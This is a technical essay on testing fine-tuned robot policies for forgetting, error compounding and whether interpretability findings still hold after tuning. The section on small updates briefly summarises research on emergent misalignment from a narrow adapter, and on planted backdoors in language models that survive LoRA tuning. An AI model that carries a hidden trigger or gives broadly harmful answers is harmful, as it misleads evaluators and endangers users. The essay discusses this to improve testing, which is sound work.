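The first measurement, which takes less work, compares the actions that the original and tuned policies plan when given the same few hundred observations and the same starting noise. The planned actions are converted into physical units. Continuous outputs almost never match exactly, so the comparison needs a rule for when two actions count as different, such as a 5-millimetre difference in hand movement or a different gripper command. The observations should include old tasks, because the two policies are supposed to differ on the new one.

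Suppose the tuned policy departs from the original in 1% of steps, and each step is independent of the others. The chance that a 300-step episode contains at least one departure is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

On average, about 206 of the 300 steps come at or after the first departure, so for most of the episode the robot may be in a situation the original policy would not have produced.

The 95% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. A policy that plans ten actions at a time and executes them all makes only 30 decisions, and if 1% of them depart, 26% of episodes contain a departure. Departures also tend to cluster at difficult moments such as the grasp. If they come in runs of 30 steps, the same 1% of steps affects only about one episode in ten. It therefore helps to report the share of episodes affected and the stage of the task where departures occur, along with the share of steps.

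Recorded frames can also hide a change in how strongly the policy corrects its own errors. Let $x$ be the distance between the robot's hand and its intended path, and suppose the policy moves the hand by $-kx$ at each step, so that

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t$$

With $k = 0.5$ the error halves at every step, while with $k = 2.1$ the hand overshoots and the error grows by 10% per step. Good demonstrations stay close to the path, and if the hand is 0.1 mm off in a recorded frame, the two planned movements differ by only 0.16 mm, well below any sensible threshold. After 50 steps in closed loop, the error is almost zero with $k = 0.5$ but 11.7 mm with $k = 2.1$, which is enough to miss a bolt hole.

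### When errors grow and when feedback corrects them

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classic analysis of this problem. A policy trained on an expert's demonstrations influences the states it later meets, so its errors can compound, and their bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length. A simple version of the argument assumes that the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still in states the expert would visit, and that a bad step costs at most 1. A mistake at step $t$ can spoil that step and every later one, so over $T$ steps

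$$\text{expected extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2$$

The same reasoning works with the original policy in place of the expert. For an episode of $T = 300$ steps and a departure rate of 0.01%, the bound is 9 bad steps. At 1% it is 900, more than the episode contains, so the bound is uninformative. If the robot recovered from every departure within one step, the expected number of bad steps at 1% would be 3.

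This bound treats each action as right or wrong, which suits policies that choose from a list of tokens. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, execution error can exceed error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die away both on their own and under the expert's control. The proof uses pairs of systems that can't be distinguished using the demonstrations, where the feedback that stabilises one system destabilises the other.

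These worst cases apply to smooth policies that choose one action from the current state, with at most a fixed kind of noise. Simchowitz and colleagues show that policies can avoid them by planning chunks of actions, or by using randomness that depends strongly on the state, as diffusion models do. Sufficiently varied expert data also helps. But if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

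Feedback corrects errors when the combined system of robot and policy is stable. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, define this by comparing two runs with states $x_t, x'_t$ and inputs $u_t, u'_t$:

$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k - u'_k\|, \qquad 0<\rho<1$$

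The effect of each difference is multiplied by $\rho$ at every step. With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, a constant input error of 1 mm never moves the robot more than 10 mm off course, however long the episode lasts. Robot arms are often close to stable in this sense when the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them. In stable systems, executing long enough chunks of actions without new feedback provably prevents errors from growing exponentially. Where the arm isn't stable by itself, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues recommend adding noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations include recoveries from small errors.

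Two policies being compared should execute the same number of actions per chunk, since changing that number can alter closed-loop behaviour even when the weights stay the same. It also helps to check whether the tuning demonstrations include recoveries, because if they don't, nothing in the new data encourages the policy to keep the recoveries it had already learned.

An evaluator can measure the effect by letting the original policy control the robot while the tuned one proposes an action for every image, and then swapping their roles. The swapped run measures how much the policies disagree in the states that the tuned policy reaches. The evaluator can also move the hand or the object by a centimetre mid-task and record whether each policy reduces the resulting error. A real robot never repeats a run exactly, so the baseline should be how far apart two runs of the original policy end up.

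### The right movement to the wrong card

Even a closed-loop success rate can combine changes that should be measured separately. GrinningFace, the emoji task from Zhang and colleagues described earlier, gives one score for *execution* (the cube lands on any card) and another for *recognition* (the card is the right one).

Overall success is the product of the execution and recognition rates, so very different policies can have the same score. A policy with 94% execution and 45% recognition, which moves well but often chooses the wrong card, succeeds in about 42% of attempts. So does a policy with 47% execution and 90% recognition, which usually chooses the right card but often drops the cube.

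Zhang and colleagues tuned their policies on 500 demonstrations from a rule-based program, which varied the starting positions of the arm, cube and cards. The demonstrations used 100 emojis, and another 100 were reserved for testing. Evaluation had three splits:

- *ID* repeats emoji combinations from the demonstrations.
- *Train* draws from the same 100 emojis but may combine them in new ways.
- *Val* uses only the reserved emojis.

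The table gives averages over five sets of 100 trials per split, for a π0-style policy with full robot pretraining and full fine-tuning. Each overall figure is the product of the figures in the other two columns.

| Split | Execution | Recognition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 91.0% | 79.2% | 72.1% |
| Train | 92.6% | 71.8% | 66.5% |
| Val | 93.6% | 45.2% | 42.3% |

Execution hardly changes between splits, so someone watching only the arm's movements would notice nothing wrong. Recognition, however, falls by 34 points to 45.2%, and this understates the loss because guessing among three cards gives 33%. If the policy guesses whenever it doesn't recognise an emoji, it recognises only about 18% of the reserved emojis, compared with 69% in the familiar combinations.

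The study then compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and training only the action expert on five starting models. These were the standard robot-pretrained policy, the vision-language model with no robot pretraining, and three policies whose pretraining respectively added emoji-recognition questions, divided actions into bins, and trained the policy to predict compressed "latent" actions as well as ordinary ones. On the standard policy, LoRA and expert-only training each improved recognition only slightly over full fine-tuning. LoRA's advantage in recognition was consistent across the other four.

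The paper gives conflicting accounts of why expert-only training did poorly even on familiar combinations. The introduction attributes this to inadequate learning of the movement, but the results section reports high execution for all three methods on the standard policy. If the results section is right, most of the shortfall must come from choosing the wrong card, even though the backbone was fixed.

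The starting model made a larger difference than the final round of tuning. LoRA tuning at the end could do little to restore recognition that robot pretraining had already weakened. The plain vision-language model passed 90% recognition after LoRA tuning, and so did a policy whose robot pretraining had trained adapters and kept the backbone fixed. Both needed about 20,000 training steps to learn the simple movement, whereas the standard policy needed 2,000 to 5,000.

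A shorter task on a real arm, touching the named card, shows the problem most clearly. Each policy made 30 attempts with reserved emojis.

| Starting model | Reached a card | Chose the right card |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robot pretraining | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Binned actions | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Latent actions | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Emoji questions during pretraining | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
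| Vision-language model, no robot pretraining | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |

Four policies have identical execution, but two choose the right card about as often as they would by guessing among three, and the other two choose it at least 80% of the time.

Recognition counts only attempts in which the cube reached a card, so a policy that hesitates and drops the cube whenever it is unsure would look better at recognition than it is. With execution above 90% this matters little, but a policy that often fails to finish needs a separate record of which object it approached.

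### Whether old tasks survive

Continual-learning studies train a policy on one task after another and retest it on the earlier ones. Forgetting is the average drop in success rate on those earlier tasks, given here in percentage points. A negative number means the success rate rose.

Policies trained with ordinary imitation learning forget much of what they learned on earlier tasks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on sequences of ten simulated LIBERO tasks. Without any data from earlier tasks, π0 lost 70 points on one set of tasks and 56 on another, and GR00T lost about 75 on both. A penalty on changing the parameters most important for earlier tasks reduced π0's losses only slightly, to 61 and 54 points.

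The resistance to forgetting in the title appears only with *replay*, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into training. With about 20% of the old data, average forgetting across four sets of tasks was −2 points for π0 and 3 for GR00T, compared with 25 for a small transformer policy without pretraining. A π0-type network trained from scratch also forgot almost nothing with replay, but it initially learned the tasks less well, succeeding in 66% of attempts compared with 86% for the robot-pretrained version. Reports of forgetting should therefore include the success rate just after each task was learned.

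Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, ran a similar test on real PiPER-X arms, training every parameter of π0.5. Their scores give partial credit for completed steps. After a sequence of five one-armed tasks, the average score on the first four fell from about 99 to 18 out of 100. On a separate sequence of two-armed tasks, it fell from about 93 to 25. When they stored 20% of the data and replayed it, scores on the earlier tasks improved slightly in both sequences. Storing only 0.2%, or one demonstration per earlier one-armed task, still limited the loss to about 9 points.

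Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations understate forgetting, because the tasks resemble one another and may overlap with pretraining data. Many studies also compute the action normalisation in advance from all tasks, including those the robot hasn't yet encountered. These objections are sound, but the simulated policies without replay also lost most of their earlier skill. The two studies average forgetting differently, so their numbers don't show how much more the real robot forgot.

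On the real robot, when the ten tasks alternated between one and two arms, replay at the usual rate failed to protect the two-armed skills, a problem that a sequence of similar tasks would miss. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to one-armed training, which teaches the policy to keep the other arm still. More replay, weighted towards two-armed tasks, fixed most of the problem. The policy also did best when the normalisation statistics from the first task stayed fixed throughout.

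The most favourable result for LoRA comes from reinforcement learning (RL), where the policy attempts a task repeatedly and training makes the actions of its more successful attempts more likely. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT this way on sequences of LIBERO tasks, without replay. Forgetting was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 points on three sets of tasks, and success on related tasks outside the sequence rose by 3 to 6 points. A sequence of 30 tasks also caused little forgetting.

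They then removed one ingredient at a time on one of the three sets. Before training, the policy succeeded in 57% of attempts at the sequence's tasks and 51.5% at the held-out tasks.

| Training | Forgetting | Final success, trained tasks | Final success, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with RL | 0.3 | 81.2% | 57.1% |
| LoRA with supervised learning | 78.7 | 29.9% | 1.1% |
| Full fine-tuning with RL | 40.9 | 7.3% | 0.0% |

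The first two rows are the best evidence that footprint alone doesn't determine behaviour in a robot policy. Both use LoRA on the same kind of model, yet one forgets almost nothing and the other loses nearly everything, including tasks that were never part of the sequence. The third row is harder to interpret because that run ended far below its starting success on the tasks it was training on. It seems to have broken down in general rather than lost old skills while gaining new ones, and other training settings might have prevented this.

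Hu, Shim and colleagues also raised the LoRA rank from 32 to 512, which trains sixteen times as many parameters. Forgetting was essentially unchanged, at 0.3 for rank 32 and 0.6 for rank 512. The size of the update, measured as the average sum of its singular values, was 0.48 at rank 32, 0.42 at rank 512 and 4.31 in full fine-tuning. In this comparison, forgetting varied with the size of the update, not the parameter count. Rank may matter more in other designs, since Hu, Shim and colleagues report that policies with diffusion-type action heads often needed a lower rank to stay stable.

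The good result has two limits. The reward records only success or failure, so this kind of RL needs a policy that already succeeds occasionally, whereas demonstrations can teach a task the policy has never completed. And although Hu, Shim and colleagues varied the camera, lighting and robot position from one training task to the next, this doesn't test whether the policy can still do an old task when the scene is later changed. A policy can still do a task in familiar scenes but fail in altered ones, as Ruiz and colleagues' π0 policy did.

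A task that the robot can no longer do may be easy to recover. In the simulated imitation study, π0 regained its best earlier success in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, starting from the backbone that had since learned another task. The small policy needed between a third and almost twice the original number of steps. Swapping parts between consecutive checkpoints showed that the newer backbone harmed the old task more than the newer action expert did. Much of what the old task needs therefore survives in some form, but the robot still fails the task until it is retrained.

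### Small updates with broad effects

Language models provide the clearest cases of a tiny footprint with a wide effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, showed that a single rank-1 adapter trained on narrowly harmful examples can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A better predictor than footprint may be how far the outputs move. Hu, Shim and colleagues explain the advantage of RL with a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues, whose paper *RL's Razor* reports that forgetting in language models tracks output divergence on the new task more closely than it tracks changes in the parameters. One version of this divergence is

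$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{tuned}}(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

averaged over inputs. If the original chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, moving to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.04, and reversing them gives 1.76. Supervised learning raises the probability of a demonstrated action however unlikely the original found it. RL learns from actions the policy already takes, so it tends to move less far. Anyone tuning a policy with action tokens can compute this on recorded frames. A flow-matching policy doesn't directly supply the probabilities, so there one would compare many sampled actions. Whether divergence predicts forgetting equally well in robots is untested, and like any measure on recorded frames it can miss a policy that has stopped correcting its errors.

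A small update can also fail to remove unwanted behavior. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) study language models with a planted "backdoor", where a trigger such as a rare word forces a wrong answer. LoRA tuning on clean data often leaves the backdoor working, while full fine-tuning can partly erase it. They argue that the main cause is the strength and direction of LoRA's updates, not low rank as such. A robot policy could similarly keep an unwanted habit from pretraining after a tuning run that looks successful, and the usual tests would miss the habit unless they included its trigger.

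### A test battery

Both policies should be tested on every row below, with the same starting positions and chunk length. The original policy's score is the baseline even on the new task, where it may be zero.

| Test | Set-up | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| New task | Scenes like the demonstrations, with new starting positions | Success, steps completed, time taken |
| Old tasks | Several skills the original has, including ones that use other arms or movements | Success before and after tuning, task by task |
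| Unfamiliar objects | New shapes, colours and symbols, handled with a familiar movement | Execution and choice of object, separately |
| Changed instructions | The same scene with another target named, or the same target in other words | Which object the hand approaches first |
| Perturbed scenes | Moved camera, different lighting, shifted robot, an object nudged during the task | Success on old and new tasks, and recovery after the nudge |

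If the tuned policy fails at old tasks, it makes sense to check the normalisation and prompt before attributing the failure to the weights. For example, the policy may be converting its actions with the new task's statistics. If a known habit or trigger is a concern, it needs its own row in the table.

Tests that change the instruction need scenes in which more than one action is possible. If the only object on the table is the one named, a policy that ignores language will pass.

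### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose the original succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts at an old task and the tuned policy in 40 of 50. The drop is 10 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{50}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

The 95% confidence interval for the drop in success rate is $10 \pm 1.96\times7.1$, or from −4 to 24 points. The tuned policy may be much worse at the old task or slightly better, so these 100 attempts don't show whether it kept the skill.

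The table shows roughly how many attempts each policy needs for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% at the usual 5% significance level.

| True success after tuning | Attempts per policy |
|---|---|
| 85% | 680 |
| 80% | 200 |
| 70% | 60 |
| 50% | 20 |

A laboratory with a real robot can usually detect only the last two. A simulator can detect the smaller drops if it matches the robot well enough. Starting both policies from the same positions and comparing the pairs often reduces the number of trials needed, because some of the variation comes from differences in how hard the starting positions are.

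Perfect scores are also uncertain. After 30 successes in 30 attempts, a true failure rate of nearly 10% is still plausible. The emoji study gives a sense of the ordinary noise. In five evaluations of the same policy on the Train split, with 100 trials each, recognition was 64%, 77%, 70%, 74% and 74%.

More attempts reduce only the uncertainty about that one checkpoint. A claim about a training method, such as "LoRA keeps old skills", also needs several training runs with different random seeds.

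## Deciding which interpretability results still hold

Anyone who tunes a popular policy may already have interpretability results for it, such as labelled SAE features, probes, or directions that make the arm move faster. Repeating all of those experiments for every new checkpoint takes a lot of work and is often unnecessary. Checking which parameters were frozen shows which findings carry over without new experiments, and a few short tests can check many of the others.

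### Three conditions

A finding about one component of the original policy carries over if three conditions hold:

- *Same function.* The component produces the same activations from the same images, instruction and joint readings. The upstream rule guarantees this if training changed neither the component nor anything that feeds it.
- *Similar inputs.* The tuned robot meets scenes and instructions like those on which researchers studied the component.
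- *Same readout.* The rest of the policy turns the component's activations into actions as before.

If tuning changed the robot's actions, no component can have kept both its function and its readout. Write the action as

$$\text{action} = g(c(x),\,x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $c(x)$ is the component's activation, and $g$ is everything else that helps turn the input into an action. If $c$ and $g$ were both unchanged, the action would be the same for every input. A finding about what drives the robot's behaviour therefore always needs some retesting after tuning.

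Findings about what a component represents are easier to keep because they don't depend on the readout. A feature's label and a probe's accuracy need only the same function and similar inputs. Causal claims, such as "silencing this feature stops the grasp", also need the same readout, as do claims about a steering vector, a direction added to the activations to change behaviour. A circuit is a chain of components that pass information to one another, so every link needs checking.

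A component's label can be wrong on new inputs even if the component is frozen. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* recorded activations in π0.5's action expert during one task and wrote them into the same layers during another. Across 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot followed the recorded task's movement 99.6% of the time. On a real UR10e arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm after recording, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. An activation pattern labelled "pick up the toy" may therefore encode a movement to one spot on the table. If the toy was always in that spot when someone labelled the pattern, the label will be wrong on a new table.

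### Which claims survive which kind of training

The table applies the conditions to findings about one backbone layer in a π0-type policy. "Survives" means the finding follows from the wiring if the inputs are similar and the preprocessing is the same. "Retest" means the finding may still hold and a short test can check it. "Lapses" means someone would have to redo the original study.

| Claim about a backbone layer | Existing action expert tuned, backbone frozen | New action expert, backbone frozen | Only later backbone layers tuned | That layer or an earlier part tuned |
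|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature's label | Survives | Survives | Survives | Retest |
| What a probe decodes | Survives | Survives | Survives | Retest |
| A feature's causal role in the action | Retest | Lapses | Retest | Retest, if the label holds |
| A circuit that ends inside the backbone | Survives | Survives | Survives if it ends before the tuned layers | Lapses |
| A circuit that runs through to the action | Retest the links in the expert | Lapses | Retest the links in tuned layers and the expert | Lapses |
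| The effect of a steering vector | Retest | Lapses | Retest | Retest |
| A safe strength for steering | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |

"Tuned" covers adapters as well as full training. The last row is strict because a small error in intervention strength can matter a great deal on a real robot. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that as features in π0.5's action expert were gradually suppressed, success fell from normal to almost nothing over a narrow range of strengths.

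### Word meanings before and after robot training

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, directly compared models before and after training. Their method uses the fact that the output of a feedforward layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is a row of the layer's weight matrix. Projecting $w_i$ onto the model's vocabulary shows which words $w_i$ makes more likely. One such vector in π0, for example, favoured "tough", "strength" and "strong". Häon and colleagues counted a vector as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 words shared a pattern.

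One study sampled ten vectors from each layer of PaliGemma and of the π0 policy built on it, and found interpretable patterns at similar rates. Robot training therefore hadn't eliminated this kind of structure. But the study compared overall rates, so it doesn't show that any particular vector kept its meaning.

Another comparison was between π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, and a checkpoint tuned on DROID, a large set of Franka arm demonstrations. The largest changes were almost all in action tokens. After tuning, common words from the DROID instructions appeared among the vectors' top words about 1.2 times as often as before.

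The steering experiments used only tuned policies. Häon and colleagues set a chosen group of neurons to a fixed value and measured the robot's movement. In an OpenVLA policy tuned on LIBERO, fixing the "fast" neurons produced hand movements about 28% larger on average than fixing the "slow" neurons. With a LoRA-tuned π0-FAST on a UR5 arm, fixing the "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and fixing the "slow" neurons gave the slowest planned movements, but fixing the "high" or "fast" neurons made little difference. Each condition had ten runs.

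These results show that word-related directions can affect a LoRA-tuned robot, but not that LoRA preserved an existing effect, because nobody measured the effect before tuning. The demonstrations also varied in height and speed by design, so tuning may have strengthened the links that the steering relied on. Häon and colleagues acknowledge they don't fully understand how tuning affects steering.

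Jin and colleagues tried the same method on a LoRA-tuned π0.5 that approached red or yellow chips. They boosted six vectors related to each colour and compared them with six random vectors, using ten runs per condition. The colour vectors didn't consistently move the arm towards the matching chips, and their results overlapped with those of the random vectors. Part of the reason may be that π0-FAST's backbone outputs the action tokens itself, while in π0.5 a change to the backbone reaches the action only through the expert's attention. But the tests also used different concepts (colour instead of speed or height), so they don't isolate the cause.

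### SAE features in tuned policies

In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues used SAEs trained on OpenVLA and π0.5 policies that could already do LIBERO tasks. They located moments when the hand's path changes, such as a grasp or a release, and ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments. They then silenced one feature at a time.

In OpenVLA's last layer, silencing a top-ranked feature lowered average success from 68.0% to 48.8%, while silencing random features had almost no effect. Silencing a top-ranked feature in π0.5's backbone lowered success by less than three percentage points on average at every layer tested. In π0.5's action expert, doing the same lowered success from 96.4% to an average of 0% to 15.2%, depending on the layer. Success fell about as much on tasks that weren't used to choose the feature, so the action expert's features seem to support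 movement in general rather than one particular event.

The backbone's features may still be in use despite their weak effects. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active features together from the backbone's earliest layer, success on one set of tasks fell from 97.8% to 8%. Doing the same in a late layer did no harm. Several features can carry the same information, and an edit in a late layer reaches fewer of the expert's layers. After tuning, a finding that silencing a feature does nothing therefore needs as much care as a finding of a large effect.

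*Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that even the way activations are fed to an SAE can determine whether it works. The researchers trained some SAEs on each token separately and others on the average over the tokens in an action chunk, then replaced the policy's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured the policy's success.

| Policy | SAE on each token | SAE on the average |
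|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |

For π0.5, averaging removes the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The best pooling method depends on the policy and on how the researcher writes the reconstruction back. In OpenVLA-OFT, the collapse disappeared when the researchers added a correction to the original activations instead of replacing them. A retest should therefore copy the original study's pooling and write-back exactly. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a change of method for an effect of tuning.

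The same paper gives an example of information that a probe can decode but the policy barely uses. Probes on the late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, but when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

### Language grounding and attention heads

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* used LIBERO-tuned checkpoints of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded steps, for instance by changing "left" to "right". It then restored the original activations in the action module, one layer at a time, and measured how much each restoration changed the error in the predicted action.

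In GR00T, reversing a direction had some of the largest estimated effects on the prediction but hardly changed the activations' CKA. A high CKA between an original and a tuned policy would therefore be poor evidence that both respond to "left" in the same way.

The study also tested attribution patching, a shortcut that uses gradients to estimate the effect of restoring an activation. Its estimates correlated at 0.946 with the measured effects in GR00T, but at only 0.089 in π0.5. A gradient-based screen could therefore easily miss important features in π0.5, so anyone using one there should also test a random sample of features directly.

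Interpretability can also guide which parameters to train. Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, scored each attention head in the backbones of π0 and π0.5 before tuning. For each frame, they predicted the action by averaging the actions from the frames in other demonstrations that produced the most similar activations in that head. They chose the 20 heads with the smallest errors, then trained rank-8 adapters on those heads' queries and the associated feedforward layers.

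With 20 demonstrations per task, the resulting π0 policies averaged 69.5% success over five tasks, compared with 53.0% for LoRA on all heads. For π0.5, the averages were 68.5% and 61.5%. The LoRA baseline trained about 1.8 billion parameters, more than half of the model, which is far more than a typical small-adapter run trains.

These results support using head scores to choose what to train, but they don't show that the chosen heads keep their roles. On one task, training only the queries gave 10% success, while also training the feedforward layers gave 80%. Much of the useful change therefore occurred outside the heads. Anyone choosing heads for another round of tuning should score them again.

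| Study | What it analysed | Direct comparison of original and tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | Word meanings of weight vectors, and steering | Yes for word meanings, no for steering |
| Jin and colleagues | SAE features in OpenVLA and π0.5 | No, tuned policies only |
| *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | SAEs, probes and replayed activations in five VLAs | No, tuned policies only |
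| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | Effects of changed instructions in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 | No, tuned policies only |
| Mitra and colleagues | Attention heads in π0 and π0.5 | Success rates only; the head scores describe the original |

None of these studies takes a labelled SAE from a policy, tunes the policy and checks the same features again. The closest evidence comes from language models.

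### Moving an SAE to a tuned language model

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on the version tuned for chat. Replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in the original model and 0.886 in the chat model, and the paper concludes that the SAE transfers.

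The reconstructions were almost as useful in the tuned model as in the original, which is encouraging. But substituting them increased the loss substantially in both models, multiplying perplexity by about 2.4 in each if the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual. The test also used web text, not the conversations for which the chat model was tuned. Similar losses don't show that each feature kept its label.

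Even a very large SAE loses information from the activations it was trained on. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, and the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. When an SAE trained on the original model is applied to a tuned one, the fair baseline is therefore its score on the original model, not perfect reconstruction.

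If an old SAE does somewhat worse after tuning, it may not need full retraining. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a short final stage to SAE training that also penalises changes in the language model's predictions. This stage used 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run, and removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss caused by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. For a flow-matching robot policy, the penalty would have to compare actions instead of word probabilities, and whether that works as well is untested. Any features that changed during this stage would also need new labels.

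### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

An SAE trained on the original model can describe the tuned model only in terms of the original's features. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on both models at once, so it can learn features that exist in only one of them. Each feature has a single strength $f_i$ but two directions, one for each model:

$$a^{\text{old}} \approx b^{\text{old}} + \sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{old}}, \qquad a^{\text{new}} \approx b^{\text{new}} + \sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{new}}$$

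If $d_i^{\text{old}}$ has almost zero length and $d_i^{\text{new}}$ doesn't, the feature appears to be new in the tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examines how this interpretation can be wrong. The penalty that keeps features sparse can shrink a weak direction to zero, so a feature both models share looks as if tuning created it.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose a feature contributes an amount $c$ to a model's activation and the crosscoder chooses a length $m$ to represent it, with a penalty of $\lambda m$. It minimises

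$$(c-m)^2 + \lambda m$$

so $m = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a feature with $c = 1$ in the tuned model gets a length of 0.85. If the same feature has $c = 0.1$ in the original, it gets a length of zero. The crosscoder then makes a tenfold increase in strength look like a new feature. To catch this error, one can take the tuned model's direction and measure how much of it is needed to explain the original's activations. Here the answer is 0.1, not zero.

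Crosscoders also need a lot of varied data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained each one on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats, then used steering to check features that seemed relevant to behaviour. A robot that produces 512 image tokens per frame at ten frames a second supplies that many activations in about 5.4 hours, but successive frames are nearly identical, so the data is far less varied than the same amount of text. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a version for narrow fine-tuning. A policy tuned on four assembly tasks is closer to that case than to general chat training.

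For most laboratories, a crosscoder is worth the effort only if the old SAE fails on the tuned policy and they want to know what replaced the old features.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't settle a causal role

Like CKA, reconstruction error depends only on a layer's activations. Tuning only π0's action expert leaves a backbone SAE's error on the same frames unchanged, even if the tuned expert reverses the effect of every feature.

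A low error can also hide the loss of something the readout needs. Suppose a layer has two independent features, $h_1$ with variance 100 and $h_2$ with variance 0.1, and the action is

$$a = 0.1\,h_1 + 10\,h_2$$

An SAE that captures $h_1$ perfectly and misses $h_2$ explains 99.9% of the variance in the activations. But $h_1$ contributes a variance of 1 to the robot's action and $h_2$ contributes 10, so the SAE misses about 91% of the variance in the action.

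Something similar can happen in real policies. In Jin and colleagues' tests, SAEs explained 99.9% of the variance at OpenVLA's layer 16 and 99.8% at layer 24. When the reconstructions replaced the activations, success fell from 68% to 0% at layer 16 and 0.2% at layer 24. Jin and colleagues suggest that small errors push the policy into the wrong action bins, and the robot often barely moves. It then receives the same image again and stays stuck. In π0.5, by contrast, success stayed above 95% at every layer they tested.

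A successful edit isn't conclusive either, because it can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a counterexample of this kind from Makelov and colleagues. A simplified version has two activations, $(p, q)$. The value of $p$ is 1 when a cup is red and −1 when it is blue, but the readout uses only $q$, which is always zero in ordinary scenes. Patching the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a blue-cup scene into a red-cup scene changes the activations from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$, and the action changes because $q$ is no longer zero. The experiment seems to show that colour controls the action, although colour has no effect on it in normal use.

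To guard against this, the researcher can check that the edited activations resemble ones the policy produces by itself. The researcher can also change the actual cup and see whether the robot responds the same way.

### A retesting procedure

The steps below are ordered from least to most effort. They require a labelled SAE from the original policy, a few hundred frames from the original study, and a few hundred from the new robot.

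1. Fill in the inventory of trained parts and find the last guaranteed activation. For any layer up to that point, only the new inputs can cause trouble, so the tests of labels can use the original policy alone.
2. Run the old SAE on both policies and both sets of frames, with the original study's pooling. Measure the unexplained variance separately for image, instruction and action tokens:

$$U = \frac{\sum_n \|a_n - \hat a_n\|^2}{\sum_n \|a_n - \bar a\|^2}$$

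   Here $\hat a_n$ is the reconstruction of activation $a_n$, and $\bar a$ is the average activation.

3. Replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure the change in the planned action, in millimetres and gripper commands. Do the same in the original policy as a baseline. If the error is small, run some closed-loop trials as well, preferably in simulation.
4. Relabel a random sample of about 50 features. The people doing it shouldn't know the old labels or which policy produced the examples.
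5. Repeat the ablations that matter most for the decision at hand, with random features as a control.
6. Retrain or adjust the SAE where it no longer describes the activations, and drop or redo the causal claims that failed.

Using both policies and both sets of frames separates the effects of training from those of new scenes. Suppose the unexplained variance came out as follows (the numbers are invented):

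| | Original policy | Tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Frames from the original study | 3% | 4% |
| Frames from the new robot | 15% | 16% |

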